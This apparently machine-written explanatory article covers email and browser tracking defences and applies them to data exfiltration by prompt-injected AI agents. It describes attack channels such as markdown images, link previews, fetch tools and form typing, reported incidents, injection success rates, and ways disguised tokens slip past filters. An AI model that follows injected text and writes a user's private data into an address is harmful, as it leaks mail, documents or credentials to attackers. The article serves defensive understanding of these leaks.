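# Web Tracking Countermeasures and Data Leaks Through Resources That AI Agents Load

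## How loading a web resource sends data out

Web pages, emails and chat messages usually contain images, fonts and other files stored on other servers. The software that displays the content fetches these files without waiting for a click. Each such fetch, called an automatic load, sends a message to the server that holds the file. Since the 1990s, advertisers and newsletter senders have used these messages to learn who reads what. Browser makers, mail services and developers of privacy tools responded with countermeasures, such as servers that fetch images in the reader's place and lists of trackers that a browser refuses to contact.

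Attackers can use the same mechanism to exfiltrate private data through AI agents, meaning to send it to a party that should not have it. An agent is a language model that reads outside content and acts through tools such as a browser, a fetch tool or a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). An agent's output can also cause files to load automatically, and an attacker who manipulates the model can get it to write private data into the address of such a file.

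### What one request contains

A banner image in a shop's newsletter has an address, or URL, that contains a host name (say `img.shop.example`), a path (`/march/banner.png`) and a query string (`r=4821`). To show the banner, the mail program looks up the host name, connects to that server and sends a short text request. The request line contains the path and query string, the headers after it contain further details, and each part gives the server's operator some information.

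| Part | What the server learns | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | Which site the request is for, including any label in front of the domain | Whoever wrote the address |
| Path | Which file, and any other text between the slashes | Whoever wrote the address |
| Query string | Named values, such as `r=4821` | Whoever wrote the address |
| Cookie | An identifier that links this request to earlier ones | The server, on an earlier visit |
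| Referrer | The page, or at least the site, that contained the image | The browser |
| IP address | The reader's network and rough location | The reader's connection |
| Time | The moment of loading | When the software displays the content |

The receiver can collect most of this without special software. Red Hat's *LogFormat* documents a web server log format that records, for every request, the IP address, the date and time, the referring page, the type of browser, and the request string "exactly as it came from the browser or client". HTTPS hides the path and query string from the networks in between, but the receiving server can still read them in full.

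The path and query string have the most room, and nothing in the protocol checks what the text in them means. Sensitive values end up there even without an attacker. Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Spill*, went through 6,094,475 URLs from public scanning services, web archives and paste sites, and flagged 12,331 that seemed to expose something sensitive, either in the address or on the page behind it. Among them were 26 live password-reset links. (The total is somewhat too high. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 10 to 15% of the hits in most categories were false alarms.)

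### Tracking pixels and composed addresses

A tracking pixel is a tiny image with an address unique to one recipient. Before a shop sends a newsletter, for example, it might assign the number 4821 to one subscriber, put that number in the image's address, and record whose it is. When a request for that address arrives, the shop knows that this subscriber opened the message and when, and it can guess the subscriber's location and device from other parts of the request. The shop already knew the number, so it learns only from the fact that the image was loaded and from the details sent with the request. Gmail and Apple Mail now hide some of those details by fetching images through their own servers.

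With an agent, the order of events changes because the model reads the content before it writes the address. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains instructions meant to manipulate the model. The manipulated model ends its summary with an image whose address contains a passage from another message. The chat window loads the image, and the attacker finds the passage in a server log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes this class of attack and notes that the user may never notice, because images and link previews load in the background. OpenAI first received a report of the attack in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

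A composed address is a URL that the model writes during a session, so it may contain private data. A pre-existing address is a URL that someone fixed before the model read any private data. The distinction determines which older defences help. If a company's server fetches an image for the user, the attacker sees the company's IP address and none of the user's cookies, which removes most of a tracking pixel's value. But the server still requests the full URL, so the attacker receives any private data in a composed address.

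### Prompt injection and the three conditions

The model writes such an address because of prompt injection, in which it follows text in outside content as if it were an instruction from its user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that exploits programs that mix a stranger's input into their own commands. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent so far. The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably distinguish between them.

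According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only if the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. The first two conditions are hard to give up in practice, because people want a mail assistant to read their mail, and mail contains text from strangers. Defenses have therefore mostly targeted the third. Willison lists fourteen such leaks in products from April 2023 to February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's iOS app. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the outbound channel without making the model less susceptible to prompt injection.

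### How far models resist

Developers train models to ignore injected text. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how well a model resists such text. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a decoy token that unlocked nothing and that it was allowed to send only to one trusted host. The tools were mock-ups that only recorded what the model tried to send. For every attack, the researchers ran a clean page and a poisoned page. They counted the attack as a success only if the agent kept the token private on the clean page and leaked it on the poisoned one, so a model that leaks the token even without an attack would not inflate the score.

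Rahman and Kim began with ten plainly worded kinds of injection, including direct orders, text hidden in the page's code and urgent appeals from a supposed IT department. OpenAI's 2024 model gpt-4o leaked the token in none of 200 trials. They then kept the leak the same and changed only how the page presented it. Some versions made sending the token look like a routine technical detail of the task, and others gave the attacker's server a name that resembled the trusted one. Across seven rewordings and one unaltered control, gpt-4o leaked in 64 of 160 trials, or 40%. Two of the rewordings caused a leak every time, and two never did. The leak rate for the smaller gpt-4o-mini rose from 10% to 62.5%, and five of the six models in the study showed a similar large gap.

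The reworded attacks seem to have succeeded because the model treated the injected step as part of its task, rather than because the wording overcame a refusal. When the researchers deleted the confidentiality rule, these attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 31.9% in a run of the same test with the rule in place, so the rule had very little effect.

The 40% figure is uncertain because it depends on which wordings the researchers chose. Paraphrases of one of the two strongest versions scored anywhere from 0 to 100%, and thirteen newly invented framings failed in all 130 trials. The agent took only one decision step, and the models are now old. The ChatGPT product also resisted the attack in all 48 valid trials with pages of this kind, for reasons Rahman and Kim could not determine from outside. These results don't measure how often a current product leaks. They do show that a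 model can score zero on one set of attacks and 100% on a rewording of the same attack, so a score of zero is hard to trust.

Newer models do better, but the pattern persists. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites and replayed them against seven models. Unmodified, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. When an attacking program revised each injection based on the target's behaviour, over up to 64 attempts, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and 95.41% against Kimi K2. Attacks that targeted the agent's answer worked better than those that required it to change something in an application (40.57% against 7.9% for Sonnet 5). This matters for resource loading because an image in a chat reply is part of the answer.

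*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, documents the strongest resistance to prompt injection on record. Sixteen cooperating attack agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of the scenarios through the first 150 attempts, and in 66% to the end. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Argon resisted almost every time, so such scores partly depend on the attacker. These percentages are not leak rates, because the attackers' goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, and the DeepMind team had switched off the protections that surround Gemini in products. Still, a persistent attacker succeeded in a third of the scenarios, which is a lot for a model with access to someone's mailbox, and Kurakin and colleagues advise against relying on model hardening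 alone.

A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues found that in 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when that was its only task. False alarms are a drawback of using a separate detector. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models at detection, flagged 14 to 15% of harmless pages.

Rahman and Kim also compared defences outside the model. A filter that searched outgoing requests for the token failed when the model disguised it, and 50% of attempts still got through, compared with 56.7% with no filter. An improved filter could decode the disguises its makers had anticipated, but it missed one they had not. Leaks fell to zero with either an allowlist, which limits the agent to listed destinations, or an agent split in two so that the part that read the page never held the secret. The researchers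 note that the allowlist's zero is true by definition, and the allowlist also blocked legitimate traffic to other hosts. But it works however the attacker words the page or the model disguises the token, because it checks only the destination.

### Where an agent causes requests

To control how data leaves, a developer first has to find every route it can take. The oldest is rendered markdown. Markdown is plain-text markup for things like headings, links and images. When a model writes a markdown image, the chat window loads the image from the address in the markup. The model only has to write text, so even a chatbot with no tools can leak data this way. Willison recounts in *33 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that GitLab's assistant Duo leaked source code from a private project this way in 2025.

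Agents with a browser also send requests when they navigate, and a page they open can pass on whatever they type. The same collection describes a February 2025 case involving Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Operator asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but the test page transmitted text as the agent typed it, so the text was sent without confirmation. Fetch tools request whatever address the model gives them, and search tools send the model's query to a search service. Code that the model writes and runs can contact any host its sandbox permits. When OpenAI gave its coding agent Codex internet access in June 2025, it left the feature off by default and let users list permitted domains and limit the agent to request types meant for reading. That limit removes the request body, where uploads normally go, but doesn't stop data from being sent in the address.

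A chat app that shows a title and picture for a link has to fetch the link first. The security firm PromptArmor warns that if an agent's message includes a link with data in its URL, this fetch sends the data out before anyone clicks. Link previews are easy to overlook because the chat app making the request belongs to neither the agent nor its developer.

Most of these requests leave no trace in the text that the user reads. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put hostile instructions into the preview information of web pages and ran an agent built on a small model 480 times. The agent leaked data with a probability of about 0.89, and checks of its visible reply missed 95% of the leaks. A stronger model may well leak less often, but checks of the reply would still miss requests that leave no trace there. Monitoring therefore has to cover egress, meaning any network traffic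 that leaves the system.

### Measuring what a defence leaves open

Few defences stop leaks completely, so it helps to measure how much data can still get out. Borders and Prakash developed such a measure for company networks in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, long before agents existed. Software that searches traffic for known secrets cannot recognise them once someone has encrypted them, which is also why the filter failed in the Framing Gap experiment. Borders and Prakash instead calculated the most data that a client could have leaked, however it was disguised.

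The method predicts each request from the pages the server has already sent and the rules of the protocol, then counts only the difference between the prediction and the actual request. An image address that the server put into a page adds nothing to the count, because the browser would load it anyway. Not requesting an image can signal up to one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A user who picks one of *n* links on a page reveals up to log₂ *n* bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one link among *n*. In half an hour of reading blogs, a browser sent 108,565 bytes of requests, of which only 351 bytes could have carried information from the user. The figure for webmail was much higher, at 37,218 of 619,661 bytes, partly because the program could not predict links that scripts generate. Borders and Prakash returned to the subject in *Quantifying Information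 Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (2009).

If we count only information that could not be predicted from what the server sent earlier, a tracking pixel reveals at most one bit (whether it was loaded), plus the time and headers of the request. When an agent composes the URL itself, the whole URL counts, because nothing the server sent earlier predicts it.

The same reasoning gives a yardstick for agents. If the model can choose freely among *N* permitted addresses, one request carries at most log₂ *N* bits, and *k* requests carry at most *k* × log₂ *N*. Compare two cases:

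- The model may write 2,000 characters of its own into an address. With 64 possible characters, each is worth 6 bits, so a single request can carry 12,000 bits, roughly a page of text.
- The model may only pick from 1,000 fixed addresses. Each choice is worth just under 10 bits, so 20 requests carry about 200 bits.

Even after twenty requests, the second arrangement can leak only 200 bits, a sixtieth of what the first can. That is too little to copy a mailbox but enough for a password, and a six-digit login code needs only 20 bits. Embrace The Red raises the same concern about OpenAI's safeguard, which fetches only addresses already known to be public. The choice among those addresses can still leak a small amount of data.

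The bound covers only the choice of address. The timing of requests can also carry information, which Borders and Prakash left out of their measurements. The bound also requires *N* to include every permitted address. A permitted host that accepts any text after its name adds an enormous number of addresses, and for 2,000 free characters the formula gives the full 12,000 bits. An allowlist containing only one such host can therefore let out as much data as having no allowlist, if the attacker can read what arrives at that host.

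## Image proxies in email: Gmail and Apple Mail

Before mail services fetched images on their users' behalf, a common defence was not to load images at all. Gmail requested a message's remote images only if the reader clicked a link to display them. Google chose this default to stop unknown senders from attacking computers and phones through images, according to *Images Now Showing* (Rae-Grant, 2013). The default also blocked tracking pixels, but a reader who clicked the link gave the sender everything that an image request normally contains.

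Blocking images by default had become less common by the time Englehardt, Han and Narayanan (2018) tested 16 mail programs and webmail sites in *I never signed up for this!*. Five still blocked images in ordinary messages, eight blocked them only in messages they classed as spam, and three always loaded them.

### What senders collected

Englehardt and colleagues also measured how much tracking commercial email contains. Their crawler visited 15,700 websites and filled in the newsletter forms it found, which produced 12,618 emails from 902 senders. They then opened every email in a simulated webmail program that ran no scripts but loaded all other content. Of these emails, 85% loaded something from a third party (a domain belonging neither to the sender nor to the site where the crawler had signed up), and 70% loaded something that popular blocklists class as a tracker. Emails that loaded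 third-party content contacted a median of two third parties, but a few contacted about 50.

In 29% of the emails, at least one third party received the reader's email address in the URL of an image or similar resource. The address was often hashed (converted into a fixed code), but this gives little protection because anyone with a list of email addresses can compute the same codes and look for a match. The researchers classed 62% of the 100,963 leaks as intentional, mostly because the sender had put the address into the message's image links. One pixel in a *Washington Examiner* newsletter set off a chain of 13 requests, in which each server redirected the mail program to the next. The newspaper's server received the address in plain text, and the advertising company LiveIntent received three hashes of it.

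These figures cover newsletters, not a typical mailbox, and a stricter mail program would have leaked less. Applying two standard blocklists cut the number of third parties that received an email address from 99 to 51. Still, the study shows that image URLs in email routinely contained personal data years before agents existed. The sender could include only data it already had, usually the recipient's email address.

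### Gmail's proxy

In December 2013, Google began to load Gmail's images through an image proxy, a server that fetches images for the user. It works as follows:

1. While delivering a message, Gmail replaces each image address with one on Google's own server.
2. When the reader opens the message, the browser or app requests the image from Google.
3. Google's server requests the original from the sender's host and passes on a re-encoded copy.

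Google also checks the images for known malware. Because this dealt with the original security concern, Gmail started showing images without asking. Users who had already chosen to be asked kept that setting, and everyone else could turn it on.

The programmer Filippo Valsorda tested Gmail's new image proxy on the day of the announcement (Valsorda, 2013, *How the new Gmail image proxy works*). He emailed himself a message containing an image hosted on his own server. The server received no request when the message appeared on his phone or when he opened his inbox on a computer. The request came when he opened the message.

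When he had loaded the image directly, his server had logged his operating system, browser version, preferred languages and a host name that pointed to a New York internet connection. When he loaded it through Gmail, the server logged a Google host and a description of an old German-language Firefox on Windows XP. *Gmail deploys image proxy servers* (2013), by the email consultancy Word to the Wise, contains the same description in a log entry from a week earlier, so the description evidently came from the proxy rather than the reader's browser.

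As a result, senders could no longer see the reader's IP address (and therefore approximate location), device details or cookies. According to Englehardt and colleagues, losing the cookies mattered most because third parties had used them to link email addresses to people's web browsing records. Services that chose images based on the reader's location also stopped working properly.

Senders could still tell whether and when a recipient first opened a message, because each recipient's pixel had its own address and Google's server requested that address when the recipient opened the message. The proxy clearly improved privacy for people who had always clicked to show images, but the new default reduced it for those who had never clicked, since senders could now see when they opened a message. Valsorda concluded that the default had become weaker on privacy and compared it to the "Seen" mark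 in a chat app.

The proxy also interferes with tracker blockers in the browser. These blockers compare URLs with a list, but Gmail rewrites all image URLs to point to Google. Englehardt and colleagues therefore judged that proxying makes leaks of email addresses worse, since the tracker still receives the email address in the original URL and the reader's own software can no longer block the request.

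### How far Gmail cached images

Early reports differed on whether Google kept copies of the images. Ars Technica wrote that Google would fetch each image once and serve it to all Gmail users from a cache, so marketers would no longer see when emails were opened at all. Word to the Wise agreed that there was a cache but pointed out that senders would still see the first time each uniquely named image was opened. Valsorda found no cache on Google's side. Every time he downloaded the image through the proxy, his server received another request.

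*Real-Time Content and Re-Open Tracking Return to Gmail* (2014), by the email marketing company Movable Ink, largely resolves the conflict. A server can attach instructions to an image about how long others may reuse it. Gmail's proxy followed the sender's instructions, but it set the reader's browser to keep the image for 24 hours regardless. If someone reopened a message during that time, the browser showed its stored copy and the sender could not detect the reopening. Valsorda's test is consistent with this if his simple server gave no permission to reuse the image and his repeated downloads bypassed the browser's stored copy.

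In March 2014, Google began letting senders override the 24-hour rule, which made repeat openings visible again. So Gmail's caching hid some repeat openings for about three months, and it never hid the first opening.

### Apple Mail Privacy Protection

To hide the first opening, a mail service has to load the image at a time unrelated to when the person reads the message. Before Apple used this idea, *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, noted that a mail server could hide when the user reads a message by fetching and storing all of the message's resources on receipt.

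Apple announced Mail Privacy Protection in June 2021 for iOS 15 and macOS Monterey. Sources differ on whether it is on by default. In *Apple Mail Now Blocks Email Trackers* (2022), Schneier says it is, but Apple's announcement, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Putting a Stop to Email Tracking Pixels With Mail Privacy Protection* (2021), leaves the choice to the user. 9to5Mac explains that Mail may offer users the feature when they first open the app.

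When Mail Privacy Protection is on, Apple Mail downloads remote content in the background whether or not the user engages with the message, according to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*. The downloads pass through two servers run by separate organisations. One has access only to the user's IP address and the other only to the content, so no single organisation can connect a reader to what they received. Google's proxy handles both the IP address and the content.

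If Apple Mail loads every tracking pixel whether or not the recipient opens the message, the sender can predict the request, so it doesn't reveal whether the message was opened, which is the one bit a tracking pixel normally reveals. This protection depends on Mail loading images in unopened messages, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

In *Analysis of iOS 15 Content Caching*, Nutt (2021) used Movable Ink's records of image loads and clicks. Movable Ink could not see directly whether the app or a reader had triggered a load, so it compared the time between load and click on iOS 14 and iOS 15. For 85% of Apple Mail users, the images were less than two minutes old when they opened the message, and for only 5% were they more than 144 minutes old. Mail did load images in the background, but often not long before the reader opened the message. The method covers only messages in which someone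 clicked a link, so it cannot show how often Mail loads images in messages that nobody opens. Nutt still concluded that opens had become an unreliable measure, because Apple requests images for all emails.

In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, Cardwell reports testing the feature on two iPhones connected to his mail account through IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mail. Even after hours, Mail fetched no images in the background. It fetched them only when he opened the message, which hid his IP address but let the sender learn that he had read it. Cardwell told Apple in early 2025, and Apple closed the report, saying that the feature worked as expected. He does not know whether others have the same problem and suggests that IMAP or his location in the UK might explain it. A test of two phones on one account can't establish how the feature works in general, but it shows that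 a reader can have it switched on and still get only the protection Gmail's proxy offers.

If Mail cannot load an image privately through Apple's servers, for instance because of a VPN, it falls back to a version of the old default and asks the user before loading the image, as Apple's *If you see 'Unable to load remote content privately'* explains. Cardwell recommends turning off background loading and blocking all remote content.

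### The same measures applied to an agent

Gmail and Apple combined several measures, and only some of them help when a model has written private data into the address.

| Measure | What a newsletter sender no longer learns | What happens to private data in a composed address |
|---|---|---|
| Not loading | Anything, unless the reader asks for the images | It stays, because no request goes out |
| Hiding the requester | IP address, cookies and device | The proxy delivers it with the rest of the URL |
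| Caching | Some repeat openings | It leaves with the first request |
| Loading early | Whether and when the reader opened the message | It leaves, unless the software also refuses addresses written later |

Email leaked private text through requested URLs before AI agents did. Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Efail* that an attacker who had obtained someone's encrypted emails could alter them and send them back. The recipient's mail program would decrypt the message and load its external content, sending the decrypted text to the attacker as part of the requested URL. According to the EFAIL website, this was possible in 25 of the 35 mail programs tested with the S/MIME encryption standard and 10 of the 28 tested with OpenPGP, another standard. Hiding the recipient's IP address would not have helped, since the attacker already knew whose mail it was and wanted only the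 contents.

The researchers advised users to turn off HTML display or decrypt messages in a separate application. Both measures keep the decrypted text away from software that loads images. Vendors patched individual programs, but other people soon published ways around the patches for Thunderbird and Apple Mail.

An image proxy for a chat assistant has the same limit, because it still requests the full composed address. GitHub, for example, loads images through a proxy, but its Copilot Chat still leaked data in 2025. A proxy can also make such leaks harder to notice, because an employer that monitors its own network sees only connections to the assistant's provider.

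Caching does not help either. A cache can avoid a request only if someone has requested the same address before, and an address containing a passage from a private email is almost certainly new. By the time the cache can serve the image, the attacker already has the passage.

Loading images early is more promising, but only if it happens before the model reads anything private. If a message contains eight images and the software fetches all of them first, the requests can't contain private data, because the sender fixed the addresses beforehand. The assistant can then show stored copies without contacting the sender again. If the software instead lets the model choose one image to load after reading private data, the choice can reveal up to three bits of that data.

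An email contains all its image addresses when it arrives, so a mail service can preload every image. It cannot preload images from addresses that a model writes later, so preloading protects an agent only if the software also refuses to load any address it did not preload.

### How Gemini treats external images

Google's assistant Gemini went back to not loading external images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a markdown sanitizer that finds external image addresses in Gemini's output and prevents the images from rendering. Google says this makes EchoLeak, an image leak that affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, "not applicable" to Gemini. The security firm Tenable independently confirmed in *The Trifecta* that Gemini no longer rendered such images.

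Blocking remote images is less of a loss for an AI assistant than it was for a mail service. Newsletters often depend on their images, and Google presented no longer having to click to display them as a benefit of its proxy. An assistant's summary of someone's email usually makes sense without images from strangers' servers. Asking the user before loading an image, as Gmail used to, would work less well for an assistant. Gmail users only had to decide whether a sender should know that they had opened a message, but a chat user would have to inspect a long URL for traces of their own data.

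The software also has to block the request, not just hide the picture. When the security firm Checkmarx tested Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the request still went out even though no image appeared in the conversation, according to its article *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*. Microsoft closed the report in November 2025 without a fix, saying that the behaviour required several non-default user actions and did not count as a vulnerability.

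Google had to close the image channel separately in each product. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found image leaks in several of them, including Vertex AI's Generative AI Studio and the research assistant NotebookLM. Google confirmed his Vertex AI report within 22 minutes and later fixed the problem, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. Rehberger reported the NotebookLM leak in December 2023, and Google had not fixed it when Willison first wrote about it in April 2024, in *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration*.

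Google published its account of the sanitizer in June 2025. That same month, the security firm Noma Security found that Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for companies, still loaded external images. An employee's routine search could bring up a document with hidden instructions, and the answer would then leak material from the company's mail, calendars and documents. Noma called the flaw GeminiJack, and its researcher Sasi Levi told TechNadu that Google had not filtered the product's HTML output.

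Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its search systems and separated it from Vertex AI Search. Those changes concern how the product retrieves documents, so they do not show whether it now also blocks external images.

Blocking all images does not affect an agent's other requests, which can also leak data. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that Gemini's browsing tool would fetch an address containing the user's saved information and location. The protections against image leaks did not apply to that tool. Google has since fixed the flaw.

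Links can also leak data, although the user has to click them. Gemini removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service recognises as dangerous, but a newly registered domain is not yet on any list. Checkmarx reported in October 2025 that a link in Gemini's answer could therefore still carry private data to an attacker. Google closed the report four days later, saying the problem was infeasible to fix.

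## Tracker blocklists in browsers and how trackers responded

A blocklist is a list of destinations that software may not contact, while all others are permitted. Google uses one, Safe Browsing, to remove dangerous links from Gemini's answers. Browser makers and volunteers have used blocklists against advertisers and trackers for about twenty years, and several large studies show how well these lists work and how trackers get around them.

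### How a filter list works

A filter list is a text file of rules that describe unwanted addresses. Before the browser sends a request, a blocker compares the address with the rules. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018), in *Who Filters the Filters*, give this example from EasyList, the most popular list against advertising:

`||betrad.com^$third-party`

Adblock Plus' *How to write filters* explains the notation:

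- `||` ties the match to the start of the domain name. It covers HTTP, HTTPS and subdomains such as `c.betrad.com`, but not an address on another site that only mentions `betrad.com` in its query string.
- `betrad.com` is the domain to block.
- `^` stands for a separator, such as a slash, a colon or the end of the address. It keeps the rule from matching a longer name that starts the same way, such as `betrad.com.example`.
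- `$third-party` limits the rule to requests from pages on other domains, so people can still visit betrad.com itself.

A rule that begins with `@@` is an exception and cancels any blocking rule that matches the same request. The blocker allows every request that no rule matches.

EasyList also has rules that hide parts of a page. These only improve its appearance, because the browser usually fetches hidden elements anyway.

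### Who maintains the lists and which browsers use them

Rick Petnel created EasyList in 2005. Four people known as Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718 now maintain it with help from a forum, according to the EasyList website. They also maintain EasyPrivacy, a supplementary list that blocks trackers. Snyder and colleagues found that only five contributors made 77% of the changes in EasyList's first nine years on GitHub. The browser company Brave says in *Supporting The Web Privacy Community* that volunteers do much of this work and that it will pay Fanboy to continue his.

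Brave has EasyList and EasyPrivacy built in. Firefox uses a list from the company Disconnect. Chrome has no built-in tracker list, so its users need an extension such as uBlock Origin, which reads EasyList, EasyPrivacy and similar lists.

Chrome limits what such an extension can do. Extensions used to receive each request and run their own code to decide whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, which was still a proposal at the time of the EasyList study, the extension gives Chrome a set of patterns and Chrome does the matching. This protects users from malicious extensions that tamper with requests, but the patterns can express less than EasyList's format. Google later made Manifest V3 compulsory, and since 2025 Chrome has supported only a reduced version of uBlock Origin, called uBlock Origin Lite.

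### How many rules matter, and how advertisers avoided them

To find out how many of EasyList's rules people need, Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018. Half were the 5,000 most popular sites, and the rest were a random sample from the remainder of the top million. The crawler recorded all requests without blocking any, and the researchers checked which ones EasyList would have blocked. Only 4,038 of the blocking and exception rules, or 9.84%, matched at least one request.

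The crawler visited at most four pages per site each day, always from the eastern United States and without logging in, so some of the unused rules probably help other users. But a few general rules accounted for most of the matches. One rule from 2010, which blocks images and embedded content from addresses containing `.com/ads/`, matched 748,330 times. Among rules that matched at all, those added during the study matched 0.65 times a day on average, compared with 6.14 times for older ones.

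The researchers also looked for files that moved to a new address after a rule had blocked them, matching the files by content. They counted 1,612 changes of domain, 84 moves to the visited site's own domain, and 249 cases where the new address no longer contained a telltale word such as "ad" or the dimensions of a banner. For example, the script that the betrad.com rule blocked moved to `c.evidon.com`. The most common move, with 499 cases, was from one of Google's advertising domains to `google.com`, which a list cannot block entirely without also blocking Google's other services.

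Most advertisers did not react, and new rules generally kept working. But the count excludes files smaller than 50 kilobytes, which include practically all tracking pixels, so it doesn't show how often tracking pixels moved.

### Trackers behind a site's own subdomain

A rule limited to third parties doesn't block a tracker that appears to belong to the site the user is visiting. A shop can arrange this by creating a subdomain, such as `metrics.shop.example`, and adding a CNAME record. This record is an alias in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into IP addresses. The browser follows the alias to the tracker's server but still treats the request as one to the shop, so it attaches any cookies that the shop has set for its whole domain. Because each shop uses its own subdomain, a blocklist needs a separate entry for every shop that uses the tracker.

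In *The CNAME of the Game* (2021), Dimova, Acar and colleagues searched for this arrangement in an October 2020 crawl of about 5.5 million pages. They identified 13 tracking companies that used it and found at least one of them on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular websites. The number of those popular sites using such a tracker had grown by 21% in 22 months, while the number using the best-known conventional trackers had fallen by 3%. Sites that adopted a disguised tracker generally kept their conventional ones.

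The arrangement also gave trackers data they may not have wanted. On 95% of the 7,797 sites where a second crawl found one of these trackers, the browser sent the tracker cookies set by other parties. Most of these cookies contained only identifiers from analytics scripts. But when the researchers registered and logged in on 50 sites, 13 leaked sensitive data to the tracker, and 10 of those leaked the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

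Blockers responded by looking up the alias. On Firefox, uBlock Origin uses DNS to find the name a subdomain points to and checks that name against its lists as well. Chrome doesn't let extensions make such lookups, so uBlock Origin blocked four of the 13 trackers only on Firefox. Brave added a similar check to its browser. Safari instead limited cookies from these trackers to seven days.

Looking up an alias helps only if it leads to a name on the blocklist. Dimova and colleagues found 35 sites that pointed their subdomain straight at the tracker's IP address, leaving no alias to check. They also warned that a site could receive the data on its own server and pass it on to the tracker. A 2025 survey of web tracking (*SoK*) describes this as an emerging practice that defences in the browser cannot stop. The browser sees only a request to the site, and the site's server contacts the tracker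 later. *SST-Guard* (2026) examined Google Analytics set up this way. About 21% of the domains involved used an alias, but it led to generic cloud infrastructure rather than a known tracker.

### Identifiers passed through links

Browsers also tried to make tracking less useful without blocking requests to trackers. Safari, Firefox and Brave introduced partitioned storage, which gives a tracker a separate set of cookies on each site that includes it. The tracker may recognise a returning visitor to a news site, but it can't tell from its cookies that the same person also visits an online shop.

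Trackers got around this by putting the identifier into the link between the two sites. When the user clicks an advertisement on the news site, a script adds a parameter such as `uid=7f3a91` to the link's query string. The browser may then pass through one or more tracking servers, called redirectors, which forward it almost immediately. The browser treats each redirector as the visited site during that brief stop, so the redirector can store the identifier in its own cookie. When the shop's page opens, a script there can read the identifier from the address.

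To measure how common this is in *Measuring UID Smuggling in the Wild*, Randall, Snoeren and colleagues (2022) built a crawler that started from 10,000 popular domains and clicked through up to ten pages from each. Three copies of the crawler simulated different users, and a fourth repeated the first copy's steps as the same user returning. The researchers treated a value as an identifier if it differed between users but stayed the same when the first user returned. Many values appeared in only one copy, often because each copy was shown a different advertisement, so the researchers sorted the remaining cases with simple filters and by hand.

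One study found identifiers passed between sites on about 8% of 10,814 distinct navigation paths. Of the 27 redirectors that seemed to exist only to pass these identifiers, 11 were missing from the Disconnect list that Firefox uses. The identifiers also spread further than the trackers had intended, because other companies' scripts on the destination page often sent the page's full address, including the identifier, to their own servers.

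### Defences that do not need the tracker's name

New redirectors can appear faster than people list them, so browser makers also developed defences based on what a site does, such as Safari's Intelligent Tracking Prevention. As Randall and colleagues describe it, Safari deletes the cookies and other data that a redirector has stored unless the user also interacts with that site directly. It flags a site as possibly passing identifiers if the site forwards the browser without a click or other action by the user, or if it appears on the same path as a site known to do so. Safari also limits cookies set by scripts to seven days, regardless of who wrote the script.

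Deleting a redirector's data also works against bounce tracking, in which a tracker inserts itself between two sites and records the visit but adds no identifier to the link. Firefox had a similar protection in 2022, but it still covered only sites named on Disconnect's list. It cleared their storage after 24 hours unless the user had visited them directly in the previous 45 days. Brave cleared a suspected redirector's storage as soon as the user closed the tab. If the link contained the final destination as a parameter, Brave went straight there without contacting the redirector.

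Parameter removal deletes the tracking identifier from a link before the browser follows it. The browser has a list of parameter names that trackers are known to use and removes any parameter on that list. From `shop.example/shoes?colour=red&uid=7f3a91`, it would remove `uid=7f3a91` and keep `colour=red`. This works without a list of tracking domains, and one entry can cover every site that uses the same parameter name, but someone has to update the list when trackers choose new names.

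### Why these defences do less against a composed address

A tracker is relatively easy to add to a blocklist because it needs to keep the same address for a long time. Thousands of websites contain that address, so many people can notice and report it. Changing it can require every customer to update a website or a DNS record. This gives blocklist maintainers time to react, and one new rule then protects everyone who uses the list.

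An attacker who manipulates an agent has few of these constraints. The injected text can contain an address on a domain the attacker registered that morning, and one successful request may be enough to get the data. EasyList's maintainers work fast (the median time between changes was about an hour), but they can't list a host that nobody has reported, and adding it the next day doesn't protect data that was already sent.

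The attacker can also use a host that many others use, such as a cloud storage service. Blocking the whole service would interfere with legitimate work, as with `google.com` in the EasyList study. A list can block one customer's part of the service, but only after someone has found it.

The size of a blocklist makes little difference to how much data can leave, because a composed address can carry just as much to any host that isn't listed. An allowlist would block such a host, though redirects can sometimes get around it.

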